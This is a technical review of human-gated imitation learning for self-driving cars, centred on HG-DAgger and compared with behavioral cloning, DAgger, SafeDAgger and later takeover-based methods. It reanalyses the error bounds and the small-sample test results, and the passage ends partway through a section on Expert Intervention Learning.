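# Learning to drive from human takeovers: HG-DAgger and the driving studies that followed

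## Why driving researchers wanted takeovers as training data

Human-gated imitation learning trains a self-driving system from a person's corrections. A partly trained program, called the *novice*, drives while an *expert*, usually a human driver, watches. When the novice errs, the expert takes the controls and drives out of trouble, and the recording of that stretch is added to the data the novice trains on next. The moment when the expert's control replaces the novice's is called a *takeover*. The method's name comes from *HG-DAgger* (2018), by Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, who tried it in a simulator and in a test car. By then engineers had been teaching cars by imitation for almost thirty years and had repeatedly run into the same fault.

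### Copying a good driver

The oldest method is behavioral cloning. A person drives while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's steering. Ordinary supervised learning then fits a function, called the *policy*, that maps each observation (the sensor readings) to an action (the steering).

In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau described doing this around 1990 with ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a modified Chevy van. The network took a 30-by-32-pixel image as input and had five hidden units. It learned a stretch of road in about five minutes while a person drove at 4 miles per hour, and could then steer the van at the van's top speed of 20 miles per hour.

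Pomerleau also saw a problem with training only on good driving. A person who drives well stays in the middle of the road, so the recording has no examples of steering back after drifting toward the verge. He used software to simulate them. It turned each camera image into 14 more, as if the van were up to 1.25 metres to one side or pointed up to 6 degrees off course, and adjusted the steering label to match.

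A quarter of a century later, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) at NVIDIA had a far larger network and about 72 hours of driving data, but they still needed to add images of the car off course. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, they wrote that "training with data from only the human driver is not sufficient", because the car would slowly drift off the road. They mounted extra cameras to the left and right, warped the images to simulate other positions, and labelled each one with the steering that would bring the car back within two seconds. The warping treats everything below the horizon as flat ground, which distorts cars, poles and trees. This did little harm to lane following, but it is harder to see how warped images could teach a car what to do after it has pulled out in front of another driver.

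On a typical drive in New Jersey, the NVIDIA car steered itself about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns. In simulator tests, the team counted each human intervention as six seconds of manual driving. If they counted the same way on the road, 98% would mean about one intervention every five minutes. In each intervention, a person demonstrated on a real road the kind of recovery that the team simulated by warping images, but the paper used interventions to score the car and did not train on them.

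### How small errors compound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) described the fault mathematically. Supervised learning assumes that the examples in training and in use come from the same distribution. A driving policy breaks this assumption because its steering determines what the camera records next.

Suppose the novice picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step, so long as it stays in situations that the expert also visits. The drive lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as it gets). If the steps were separate exam questions, the expected number of errors would be Tε. But the first error may carry the car somewhere the expert never went. The training error gives no assurance there, and in the worst case every remaining step goes wrong too. So there are T chances to go astray, each with probability ε, and each can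 spoil up to T steps:

J(novice) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost of a drive. With an error of 0.01 and 100 steps, Tε is 1 and T²ε is 100. Since 100 is also the most that such a drive can cost, the bound at that point guarantees nothing at all. It is a ceiling and not a forecast. A novice that never recovered from its first mistake would average about 37 bad steps out of the 100, which is still a long way from 1. Nor can better mathematics remove the square in general: Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point to constructed problems in which the extra cost really does grow that way.

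Theorists have since debated how general the problem is. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proved that behavioral cloning can achieve linear growth in T. The result requires logarithmic loss in training, an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, and a policy that does not change over time. Under those conditions, and without further assumptions, asking the expert for help along the way has no benefit.

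Steering, however, is continuous, and imitation can fail more badly when actions are continuous. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that a smooth, deterministic imitator can make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that damps out disturbances by itself. More complex policies, such as ones that commit to several actions at a time, can avoid this growth, and so can expert data that are sufficiently "spread". *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) builds on that result and studies both remedies.

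These are statements about worst cases. Foster and colleagues also trained a simulated walking robot, which has continuous actions, and its shortfall did not grow with the horizon. Whether a given car's shortfall grows has to be tested, and by its builders' account, the NVIDIA car's did grow.

### DAgger

If the novice fails in places that the expert never visits, researchers can let the novice drive there and ask the expert what to do. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced this method, called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), in the same 2010 paper.

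1. The expert drives, and behavioral cloning on the recording yields a first novice.
2. The car drives again. At every step a weighted coin toss settles who controls it: the expert with probability β, the novice with probability 1 − β.
3. The expert labels every state the car visited with the action the expert would take there, no matter who was driving.
4. The new labels join all the old ones, a new novice trains on the whole collection, β goes down, and the process returns to step 2.
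5. After N rounds, the novice that does best on validation data is the result.

The parameter β normally starts at 1 and shrinks by a constant factor each round. In the simplest version, it drops to 0 after the first round, which the authors found often worked best.

They tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, with a human expert supplying the steering labels. The track floats in space, so a kart that strays falls off. Behavioral cloning did not improve with more laps of data, because good laps are much alike. DAgger collected one lap per round, or about 1,000 examples, and after 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off.

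The guarantee replaces one factor of T with a number u:

J(novice) ≤ J(expert) + uTε + O(1)

Here ε is the error of the best single policy on the data from all the rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. With u = 1 and ε = 0.01, the middle term over 100 steps is again 1.

The bound depends heavily on u, which stays small if the expert can correct a mistake within a few steps, such as a wobble in an empty lane. A jerk of the wheel beside a concrete barrier is harder to correct, and as u approaches T, the bound again grows with the square of T. The proof also requires the average of β to go to zero, so that the data come to reflect the novice's own driving. The learning method must have an average loss over the rounds that approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight, a property called *no regret*, which neural networks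 do not in general guarantee. Finally, ε is small only if some available policy can fit the expert's answers everywhere the novices went, including during messy recoveries.

### What happens when the expert is a person

All of this assumes an expert who gives the right answer in every state. A planning program can do that, but a person has to do it by turning a steering wheel that has no effect on the car.

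Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, tried this with a small drone that had to avoid trees. The drone followed the novice's commands while a pilot moved a joystick to record the correct ones. The pilot could easily judge which way to turn, but not how far. Without any response from the drone, he tended to turn too hard, and the novice learned to copy this. He was also late because he was reacting to the novice's flying. The team drew a line on the video to show where the stick was pointing, and replayed flights at a third of their speed for labelling. For safety, they let the pilot take over or force a landing, although pure DAgger would also have used labels from the crashes.

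After three rounds of the patched procedure indoors, the pilot no longer had to step in. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) reported a more discouraging result in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*. Ten students taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster, either by steering the arm or by a DAgger-style procedure in which they used a mouse to correct its attempts on video. From 60 demonstrations each, policies trained on direct steering succeeded about 60% of the time, and those trained on corrections about 40%. When five of the students then tried to reproduce their own steering through the correction interface, the correlation between the two was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for extending the arm.

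Laskey and colleagues also found that, in simulation, DAgger's advantage appeared with a simple linear model and vanished with a highly flexible one. This suggests that a big enough network with enough ordinary demonstrations might not need corrections. That may be true for pushing blocks around a table, where a slip rarely ends the attempt. But mistakes on a road are more serious, and the NVIDIA team still needed examples of recovery even with a deep network.

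Setting β above zero gives the human some real control, but at random moments. At the kart game's rate of five decisions a second, a β of 0.5 would switch control between the driver and the learned policy two or three times every second. Kelly and colleagues argued that a driver feels this as lag in the steering, begins to compensate, and supplies labels that no longer resemble normal driving. They drew the argument from research on pilots, who can make an aircraft oscillate by correcting their own corrections. A higher β reduces the problem by giving the driver more control, but at β = 1 the method is behavioral cloning again.

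DAgger is also dangerous to use on a real car, because it learns from the novice's mistakes by letting the novice make them. This is harmless in a kart game, but on the road it means letting a half-trained network control a 1.5-tonne vehicle.

### SafeDAgger

In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang and Cho (2016) proposed the first remedy aimed at driving. They objected that DAgger requires a label for every state, that people label badly without feedback, and that constant labeling would exhaust a driver. Their method, SafeDAgger, adds a second, smaller network that estimates whether the novice can currently be trusted.

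This safety classifier uses the novice's internal features to predict whether the novice's steering is close to what the expert's would be. "Close" meant a difference of at most 0.05 on a steering scale from −1 to 1, or a squared difference of at most 0.0025. By that standard, about a fifth of the initial examples were unsafe. During data collection, the novice drives until the classifier flags a state as unsafe, and then the expert drives. Only the flagged states enter the training set. Both networks then train again before the next round.

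Zhang and Cho tested this in TORCS, a racing simulator, on three tracks that the novice had not trained on. A novice trained only by behavioral cloning drove without failure when the classifier could hand control to the expert, who drove 7.11% of the time on empty tracks and 10.81% in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the novice drove perfectly on its own. Ordinary DAgger improved more slowly with the same number of randomly picked training examples, so the gain came from choosing the hard moments.

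The expert in these experiments was a rule-based program with direct access to the positions and speeds of the other cars. It never tired, and it could take control between one frame and the next. The study shows that a classifier can pick useful moments for a correction, but it does not test whether a human could respond to them.

### Who decides, and who keeps the car safe

SafeDAgger is *robot-gated*, meaning the system determines when control switches. In a *human-gated* method, the person decides. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) describe the tradeoff in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*. Human gating uses a person's ability to anticipate trouble, but the person has to watch the whole time. Robot gating removes the need for constant watching, provided the system can detect when it is about to fail.

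A robot often cannot tell when it needs help. Many robot-gated methods train several networks and request help when their outputs disagree. Cai and colleagues show two moments from a driving simulator where this fails. In one, the car in front swerves and a human would take over, but the networks agree, so no request is made. In the other, an experienced novice handles a curve well, but the method requests help anyway. These are only illustrations, and Cai and colleagues were promoting their own robot-gated method, but a driver would want help in a case like the first.

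In a car, robot gating can hand a person the wheel at speed with no warning, a difficulty that laboratory robots mostly avoid. *LazyDAgger* (2021), a robot-gated method concerned with how often control switches, assumes that the robot can pause while it waits for its supervisor. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) reduces switching by making the test for returning control to the robot stricter than the test for taking it away. Neither approach solves this problem. Zhang and Cho trained one version of their classifier to predict trouble a second ahead, with similar results, but a second is not long for somebody who has been looking elsewhere. If the human has to watch the road anyway, there is much less reason to use robot gating in a real car.

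In *BlenDAgger*, Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026) mix the person's command with the policy's during a correction instead of switching between them. On two real tasks with robot arms, the resulting policies had success rates at least 30 percentage points higher than those trained with HG-DAgger. The researchers did not test the method on cars.

Whichever way the gate works, a real car needs a *safety driver*, a person on board whose job is to prevent accidents. The expert's job is different, although one person may do both, as the drone pilot did. In the HG-DAgger test car, a safety driver monitored the vehicle while the expert corrected the novice from a second steering wheel and set of pedals. The difference matters once takeovers become training data, because a safety driver who brakes hard when something looks wrong has done the job properly but may have recorded an action that nobody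 would want a car to copy.

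## HG-DAgger in simulation and in a test car, 2018–2019

DAgger switches control at random and SafeDAgger uses a classifier, but Kelly and colleagues let the driver decide when to switch. They assumed that people give better labels when they have uninterrupted control of the car for a while, because good steering depends on feeling how the car responds. They presented the method at the robotics conference ICRA in Montreal in May 2019.

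### The algorithm

HG-DAgger runs as follows.

1. The expert drives, and behavioral cloning on the recording yields a first novice.
2. The novice drives while the expert watches. The expert takes over on judging that the car has entered an unsafe state.
3. The expert drives back to a safe state and returns control. The computer records the expert's action at every step of this stretch. It also logs how unsure the novice was at the moment of the takeover.
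4. After several drives, the new recordings join all the earlier data, a new novice trains on the whole collection, and the process returns to step 2.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, the output is the last novice, plus a warning threshold computed from the log.

Kelly and colleagues write the human's decision as a gating function g(x), which is 1 if the expert judges the state x unsafe and 0 otherwise. The action that the car carries out is

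g(x) · π_H(x) + (1 − g(x)) · π_N(o)

where π_H is the human's policy, π_N is the novice's, and o is the part of the state that the novice can observe. Since g is always 0 or 1, the two commands never mix. The formula makes the driver look tidier than any driver is. It ties the decision to the present state alone, while a real person may hold on to the wheel for some time after the danger has passed, or judge the same gap differently an hour later.

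HG-DAgger adds training data only while the expert is driving, whereas DAgger collects a label at every step, whoever is driving. HG-DAgger discards everything the novice did alone, including good driving that the expert saw no reason to interrupt and the moments just before each takeover, when the novice was making its mistake. As a result, the novice gets many examples of recovering from mistakes and few of avoiding them, apart from the ordinary driving in the first recording.

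The length of that gap depends on how quickly the driver reacts. Kobayashi (2025) points out in *CubeDAgger* that a human who decides when to switch will switch late. A delay is harmless when a robot arm is handling a stationary object, but it can be serious in a system that is already moving. At 5 metres per second, a one-second reaction time leaves 5 metres of bad driving unlabelled.

Discarding data also means that DAgger's error bound no longer applies. The bound assumes that the expert labels the states the novice reaches when it drives, and HG-DAgger labels only some of them. Kelly and colleagues give no replacement bound, so their support for the method is experimental.

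### Doubt and its threshold

The novice in HG-DAgger is an *ensemble*, meaning several neural networks that learn the same task. Where the training data are plentiful, the networks tend to agree. Where data are thin, they tend to differ, and Kelly and colleagues call the size of the disagreement *doubt*. The novice controls two things, steering and speed. If v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the networks' outputs for each, then

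doubt = √(v₁² + v₂²)

so that variances of 0.03 and 0.04 give a doubt of 0.05.

The idea of using a novice's doubt as a guide to danger comes from *EnsembleDAgger*, by Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), two of whom also worked on HG-DAgger. They reasoned that experts keep away from danger, so dangerous states are rare in the data, and a novice in an unfamiliar state is probably closer to an accident. This is only a rule of thumb, since an empty road of an unusual width might raise doubt without posing any risk. HG-DAgger also weakens the link between doubt and danger, because every takeover adds data from states near danger and makes such states more familiar. The novice should then handle them better, so its doubt may still track its chance of failing, but it becomes a poorer guide to how dangerous the state itself is.

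EnsembleDAgger lets the novice act only if its action is close enough to the expert's and its doubt is low enough. Someone has to set both limits by hand. Kobayashi also objects to setting the doubt limit this way, because nobody knows before training how far apart the networks' outputs will lie.

Kelly and colleagues logged the novice's doubt each time the driver took over, and set the threshold τ to the mean of the last quarter of the entries. They left out the earlier entries because those came from cruder versions of the novice that were unlike the final one.

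Because τ is a mean of the logged doubt values, some of those values lie below it unless all are equal. In those cases, the driver saw danger in a state that the threshold classes as safe. A driver's slow reactions probably also raise τ, since the log then records doubt after the car is in more danger.

Kelly and colleagues proposed using the threshold τ after training to decide when to hand the car from the novice to a more cautious controller. They tested whether τ could separate risky states from safe ones, but did not test the handover.

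### The driving task

The task was to weave between parked cars on a one-way road without leaving the road. It had two lanes, each 3 metres wide, with a car parked about every 30 metres in a randomly chosen lane.

The novice took seven numbers as input: the car's distance from the median, its heading, its speed, the distances to the two edges of its lane, and the distance to the next parked car in each lane. It output a steering angle and a speed. Because it had no camera and did not have to find the road or the obstacles in an image, its problem was far smaller than that of ALVINN or the NVIDIA car.

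All three methods started from the same novice, trained by behavioral cloning on 10,000 expert labels. Each method then ran for five rounds and added 2,000 labels per round, except that HG-DAgger added fewer in its last round because the novice by then avoided most unsafe states without help. For DAgger, the share of steps at which the human expert controlled the car, β, began at 0.85 and shrank by a factor of 0.85 after each round, so it was still 0.44 in the last round.

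Kelly and colleagues found HG-DAgger more efficient than DAgger when they plotted performance against the number of expert labels, but they did not plot it against the expert's total time. DAgger collects a label at every step of driving, while HG-DAgger collects labels only during the expert's corrections. If the expert drove a fifth of the time, HG-DAgger would need 10,000 steps to collect the 2,000 labels that DAgger collects in 2,000 steps, and the expert would have to pay attention throughout.

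### Results in simulation

For the simulated tests, Kelly and colleagues used a bicycle model, which treats each axle as a single wheel, and gave it the measurements of their test car. After each round, they tested every method's novice on the same eight random layouts and counted collisions and road departures per metre. They counted a departure when the car's centre of mass left the road.

Both rates fell faster and more steadily with HG-DAgger than with DAgger or behavioral cloning, and DAgger became erratic in the later rounds. Using the same layouts for all three methods was sensible, but with only eight, one unlucky layout can shift an average considerably.

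They next tested the doubt threshold by starting the final novice from states with doubt either below or above τ.

| Starting state | Collisions per 1,000 m | Road departures per 1,000 m | Mean length of a departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt below τ | 0.607 | 0.607 | 1.6 s |
| Doubt above τ | 7.533 | 12.092 | 3.7 s |

The novice had one collision every 1.6 kilometres below the threshold and one every 130 metres above it. Kelly and colleagues did not publish the underlying counts. If each rate is a total divided by a distance, the smallest whole numbers that fit the rates above the threshold are 38 collisions and 61 road departures in about 5 kilometres. The rates below the threshold would come from three of each over a similar distance. A difference between 3 and 38 collisions would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

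The choice of starting states raises more doubts than the arithmetic. Kelly and colleagues wanted fairly ordinary ones, so that they would not just be comparing normal driving with hopeless situations. They allowed headings up to 15 degrees off and speeds of 4 to 5 metres per second. But they also allowed positions up to 6 metres to either side of the median, a range of 12 metres on a road 6 metres wide. Some starts may therefore have been off the road, which would inflate the departure figures if the novice's doubt was also higher there. The printed conditions also put the next parked car less than 8 metres ahead in both lanes, which is impossible if parked cars stand 30 metres apart, though this may be a misprint.

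Kelly and colleagues also tested the learned threshold τ with a novice trained on the real car. For 40 random layouts, they divided the area around the car into small cells and checked whether τ separated free space from parked cars and ground beyond the road. The learned value was close to the best possible on every measure they tried. In a sample layout, tripling it marked dangerous areas as safe, and cutting it to a third marked safe areas as dangerous. They add that free space only approximates safety, because a car can be in free space and already unable to avoid a crash.

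So the threshold is informative about risk, at least on this road. It is unknown whether it works better than a simpler warning, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. Adeet Parikh (2022), in slides for a robot-learning course at the University of Texas at Austin, noted that the paper also lacks a comparison with EnsembleDAgger, the source of the doubt measure.

### Why did DAgger become unstable?

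Kelly and colleagues suspected that the cause was steering lag, which they expected drivers to feel under shared control and to feel more as β fell. They presented this as a hypothesis and did not test it.

The lag grew from round to round. When control is assigned at random at every step, with probability β of going to the driver, a command waits on average (1 − β)/β steps before the car next obeys the driver, which is about 0.2 of a step in the first round and 1.25 steps in the fifth. Control switches between one step and the next with probability 2β(1 − β), which is 26% in the first round, 47% in the third and 49% in the fifth. If drivers mind the switching more than the waiting, the third round should have been almost as bad as the last.

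Some evidence suggests that drivers label badly when a car does not respond to their steering. In *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings*, Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay (2021) had 34 people watch twelve recorded drives in a simulator and turn a steering wheel, which did not control the car, to show what the car should have done. The researchers compared each person's steering with that of a planning program. Some people steered too far or not far enough, and some steered too early or too late. These habits were consistent enough that a network trained on them could correct a person's labels on a drive held out from training, bringing the labels 63% closer to the program's.

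This supports the general worry about shared control better than it supports the specific explanation about lag. A driver who is only adapting to a sluggish car has no obvious reason to steer early. The participants also had no control, whereas the DAgger driver always had at least 44%. Schrum and colleagues did not compare the participants' labels with steering in a car that responded.

A bigger problem for the lag hypothesis is that behavioral cloning also got worse in simulation as the data grew, as Parikh observed. The expert for cloning had full control throughout and could not have felt any lag from sharing the wheel. Whatever made cloning worse may have affected DAgger too, and with eight test layouts, it may have been just noise. Kun Qian (2021), in slides for an earlier year of the same course, attributed DAgger's decline to a mismatch between training and test data rather than to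 the driver.

DAgger can also deteriorate with a perfect expert. Cheng and Boots (2018), in *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning*, built a tiny example with two steps. A policy is a single number x, used as the action at both steps. The first action moves the system to the state 10x, and the expert's answer there is always to match the state. The best policy is x = 0, which keeps everything at zero. Suppose training starts slightly wrong, at x = 1:

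- The system goes to 10, the expert's answer is 10, and the next policy is 10.
- The system goes to 100. The average of the answers 10 and 100 is 55, which becomes the next policy.
- The system goes to 550. The average of 10, 100 and 550 is 220, and so on upward.

Each novice fits the expert's past answers as well as it can, but each is worse than the one before. If the first action is multiplied by a number below 1 instead of by 10, the same procedure settles to zero.

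Cheng and Boots proved that the sequence converges if a certain ratio is below 1. The numerator measures how strongly a change in the policy changes the training problem, and the denominator measures how sharply the training loss penalizes a departure from the best fit. *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm* (2018) restates the result in terms of regret. If the ratio is below 1, the average gap between each round's novice and the best possible novice for that round's data shrinks to zero. Nobody has measured the ratio for the parked-car task, and the proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally do not have. The example shows only that DAgger can go wrong without a falling β or an irritated driver.

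Such a decline is also consistent with DAgger's original guarantee. Ross and colleagues proved that some novice in the sequence is good, but not necessarily the last one. Someone following their method would choose the novice that did best on validation data, and so would not use one from a bad fifth round.

Laskey and colleagues found another way DAgger can fail. They simulated a simple robot whose mass was four times greater in one corner of its world. A good demonstrator never entered that corner, so a linear policy could copy the demonstrations perfectly. DAgger's novice did enter it and collected labels that called for a different kind of control, and a linear policy could not fit both sets of labels. A car that has drifted close to a parked vehicle may likewise need steering unlike anything in normal driving, although HG-DAgger used neural networks, which can fit nonlinear policies.

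Robot-arm experiments by Smith and colleagues also cast doubt on the premise behind human gating, that people need uninterrupted control to give good labels. In a simulated coffee-making task, they tried a fixed half-and-half mix of human and policy commands. After three rounds, the policy trained this way succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 5% for HG-DAgger's, even though the arm took a median of 1.15 seconds to follow the operator's command closely, compared with 0.15 seconds under HG-DAgger. Another version adjusted the mix to the situation but trained only on the human's part of the commands, and it reached 23%.

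These success rates are low, and most of the variants were trained only once. An arm reaching for a mug can also wait a second, unlike a car approaching a parked vehicle. Still, the operators' delay was real and measured, and their data were more useful than data from full takeovers.

Kelly and colleagues could have tested the lag hypothesis directly, with fairly little work, by repeating the simulated DAgger runs with a program as the expert. If the later rounds had still gone wrong, lag could not have been the main cause. They could also have compared the driver's labels under shared control with the same driver's steering in similar states under full control. Without either test, lag is only a plausible contributor.

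### On the test car

The test car was an MG-GS, a sport utility vehicle supplied by the carmaker SAIC, whose innovation centre funded the work. It carried lidar and precise positioning equipment. The road and the parked cars existed only in software, and the expert could see the simulated road. The expert took over by turning a second steering wheel and returned control by pressing a button, while a safety driver watched.

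A "collision" therefore meant that the real car had driven through the position of a simulated one. This was a sound way to avoid wrecking cars while testing the novice on a real vehicle's steering and acceleration, but it did not test whether the novice could cope with moving traffic or with sensors that misjudge where an obstacle is.

Kelly and colleagues drove each method's novice through the same five random layouts.

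| Method | Collisions | Collisions per km | Road departures | Departures per km | Steering distance from human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | 1 | 0.97 | 6 | 5.84 | 0.1173 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1.02 | 1 | 1.02 | 0.1057 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0834 |

The last column compares how often the novice and the human used each steering angle. It gives the Bhattacharyya distance, −ln Σ√(pq), where p and q are the two shares of time spent at a given angle. A distance of zero means that the distributions are identical. HG-DAgger's distance was 21% smaller than DAgger's, but the overlap with human steering, Σ√(pq), differed little. It was about 0.92 for HG-DAgger, 0.90 for DAgger and 0.89 for cloning. The measure also ignores timing, so a car that steered by the right amounts at the wrong moments could score perfectly.

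The collision figures come from very little driving. The cloned novice had one collision, at a rate of 0.000973 per metre, which implies that it drove 1,028 metres. The same calculation for DAgger gives 980 metres. HG-DAgger's distance can't be calculated this way because it had no collisions, but the totals for all three methods cover the first 5,000 samples, so it probably drove about a kilometre too, unless its speed was very different. At 4 to 5 metres per second, the speeds at which the simulated threshold tests began, a kilometre takes around four minutes.

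If collisions happen at random, at an average rate of r per kilometre, the chance of driving a kilometre without one is e^(−r), which falls to 5% when r is 3. HG-DAgger's one kilometre without a collision therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3 collisions per kilometre. Both of the other methods had about 1 collision per kilometre, and a car with an average rate of 1 would still drive a single kilometre without a collision 37% of the time.

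The road departures are more informative. If HG-DAgger and cloning were equally likely to leave the road, the chance of all six departures being cloning's would be 1 in 64. This overstates the evidence somewhat, because a novice that misjudges one kind of gap will probably misjudge it again, so six departures on five layouts may reflect only two or three distinct faults. The same chance for DAgger's single departure is 1 in 2. The car test therefore gives some reason to think that HG-DAgger keeps to the road better than cloning, but almost none to prefer it to DAgger, and the comparison with DAgger is the one that would show whether human gating helps.

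Driving about 5 kilometres with each method could have given a firmer answer. If DAgger kept colliding about once per kilometre, it would have about five collisions over that distance. If HG-DAgger had none, the chance of all five collisions being DAgger's would be 1 in 32 if the methods were equally safe. Training results also vary from run to run, so it would help to train each method several times, though that takes much more work than driving further.

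Kelly and colleagues said they also used a simulator because some of their tests would have taken far too long on a real car or put people at risk. The simulated results are the stronger part of the paper. The car results point in the same direction, but there are too few of them to check the simulated results.

### The takeovers themselves

Kelly and colleagues do not report how often the expert took over, how long the corrections lasted, or how either changed from round to round. The shortage of labels in the last round suggests that takeovers became rarer or shorter, but it does not show by how much. The number of takeovers also affects how stable the threshold τ is, because τ is a mean over a quarter of the log. With 200 entries in the log, τ would be fairly stable, but with 12 it would be an average of only three entries.

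Interventions are not hard to count. *Autonomous Driving via Imitation Learning in a Small-Scale Automotive Platform*, a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, compared behavioral cloning with HG-DAgger on a go-kart and measured interventions per lap and the distance driven without an accident. HG-DAgger performed better, although this evaluation was also short, at three laps. Later driving papers that use HG-DAgger as a baseline usually report some measure of human involvement too.

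More seriously, Kelly and colleagues did not examine how far the car had already strayed when the expert took the wheel. A driver who waits until a parked car is 3 metres away can record only a violent swerve. The novice will learn that swerve as the correct response at 3 metres, and nothing in the recording will show that the driver should have steered much earlier. Kelly and colleagues also argued that human gating makes training safer, because the expert steps in before the novice does harm, but they give no count of collisions or road departures during training for any of the three methods. They do not say whether the safety driver ever had to override the expert.

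## Takeovers as a signal of what went wrong, 2018–2022

Kelly and colleagues trained their novice on what the expert did after taking the controls, and used the timing of takeovers only to set a warning threshold. But a driver who takes over is also judging the last few seconds of driving, and may be approving of the driving when a minute passes without a takeover. From 2018 onward, several groups tried to train on these judgements as well.

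### Distance driven as the reward

*Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) used the moment of the takeover but, unlike HG-DAgger, discarded the steering that followed. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a numerical reward instead of from examples. The reward was the car's forward speed, and each episode ended when the safety driver took over, so the total reward was roughly the distance driven before a takeover.

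The algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradients, trains two networks. The *actor* turns the camera image, speed and steering angle into a new steering angle and a target speed. The *critic* estimates Q(s, a), the future reward after taking action a in state s. Training moves this estimate toward

r + γ(1 − d) · Q(s′, π(s′))

where r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state, π is the actor's policy, and d is 1 if the episode ended there and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ was 0.9. If every step earns 1, a car with an endless clear run ahead has a value of 10. Ten steps from a takeover the value is 6.5, and on the last step it is 1. The takeover therefore lowers the value of the steps before it, especially the last few, although nobody has labelled them. The actor shifts toward actions with higher estimates, while random noise in its commands makes the car try alternatives.

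The car, a two-seat electric Renault Twizy, drove on a 250-metre stretch of private road. An episode also ended if the car exceeded 10 kilometres per hour. After each episode, the safety driver put the car back in the centre of the lane while the on-board computer trained the networks for about 25 seconds. One version learned from raw images, and another learned from short codes that a second network, a variational autoencoder, made from those images. The table counts *disengagements*, which are switches from automated to manual driving for any reason.

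| Policy | Training episodes | Training distance | Training time | Disengagements in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | – | – | – | 34 |
| Straight ahead, constant speed | – | – | – | 11 |
| Trained on raw images | 35 | 298.8 m | 37 min | 1 |
| Trained on compressed images | 11 | 195.5 m | 15 min | 0 |

The best policy learned to follow the lane after driving less than one full length of the road in training. This is impressive for a method that had no examples of good driving, though Kendall and colleagues had first tuned its settings in a simulator. They also report only the best performance of each version. After one run without a takeover, the average could still be as high as about three takeovers per run, at 95% confidence.

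A safety driver may take over for reasons other than bad driving, such as another motorist wanting to use the road. Without correction, the car would learn to avoid whatever it had been doing at the time. Kendall and colleagues therefore added an "undo" command that deleted the episode and restored the networks to their earlier state. A person had to sort the takeovers by cause, which was easy with a few dozen short episodes.

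They also expected the reward to become less useful as the car improved, because takeovers would become rare. A takeover indicates only that something went wrong, while the driver's steering would have shown what to do about it.

### Expert Intervention Learning

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues used both kinds of information in *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021), after presenting a first version of the method, called EIL, in 2020. They assume that the expert considers certain state-action pairs *good enough*. The expert lets the novice drive as long as it stays within these pairs, even if the expert would have driven differently, and takes over as soon as it leaves them.

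The novice has a function Q(s, a) that scores each action, and it always picks the action with the lowest score. Spencer and colleagues call this a value function, but unlike Kendall's critic it does not predict future reward. It only has to put actions on the correct side of a threshold B and rank the expert's choice first. Each drive gives up to three kinds of constraint:

- While the expert leaves the novice alone, its actions are good enough, so Q(s, a) ≤ B.
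- In the last stretch before a takeover, its actions are bad, so Q(s, a) > B.
- After a takeover, the expert's action a is better than any other action a′, so Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′).

A drive without a takeover gives only the first kind. To train on the constraints, Spencer and colleagues turn each one into a penalty that grows with the size of the violation:

- good-enough driving: max(0, Q(s, a) − B)
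- bad driving: max(0, B − Q(s, a))
- the expert's driving: Σ max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)), summed over the other actions

The total loss is the sum of the first two penalties plus λ times the third. If B is 0 and the novice's score for its action just before a takeover was −0.3, the penalty is 0.3. Training raises the score until the novice chooses a different action. HG-DAgger corresponds to using only the third penalty.

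Under the penalties as printed, a function that gives every action the score B has a total loss of zero, even though it does not distinguish good driving from bad. The original constraints exclude this function because two of them are strict inequalities, but the penalties do not preserve that strictness. Requiring a small margin between scores would restore it.

The loophole also weakens the method's guarantee, which resembles DAgger's. Spencer and colleagues prove that at least one novice in the sequence has an expected loss of at most ε + γ on its own driving, where ε is the loss of the best fixed parameters in hindsight and γ is the average regret, which shrinks toward zero over the rounds. But a low loss guarantees few takeovers only if the loss distinguishes good driving from bad.

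The EIL paper argues against HG-DAgger with a small counterexample. A novice goes left at a fork and gets into trouble, so the expert takes over and demonstrates the way out. HG-DAgger records only the way out. A novice that always goes left and then copies the expert perfectly therefore has no training error, even though the expert has to rescue it every time. EIL penalizes the left turn because a takeover followed it. The example leaves out HG-DAgger's initial recording of ordinary driving, which would probably show the expert going right at the fork. The argument applies better to situations missing from that recording.

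### A minute of expert control

Spencer and colleagues say that EIL learned to avoid collisions from scratch with about one minute of expert control. The novice was a one-tenth-scale car that knew its position on a map and chose among 64 manoeuvres, each about 3 metres long. It scored each manoeuvre with a weighted sum of five quantities: whether the manoeuvre crossed a boundary, how sharply it curved, its distance from the nearest obstacle, its distance from the planned path, and a constant. The novice so had only five weights to learn, and it started with one full example drive.

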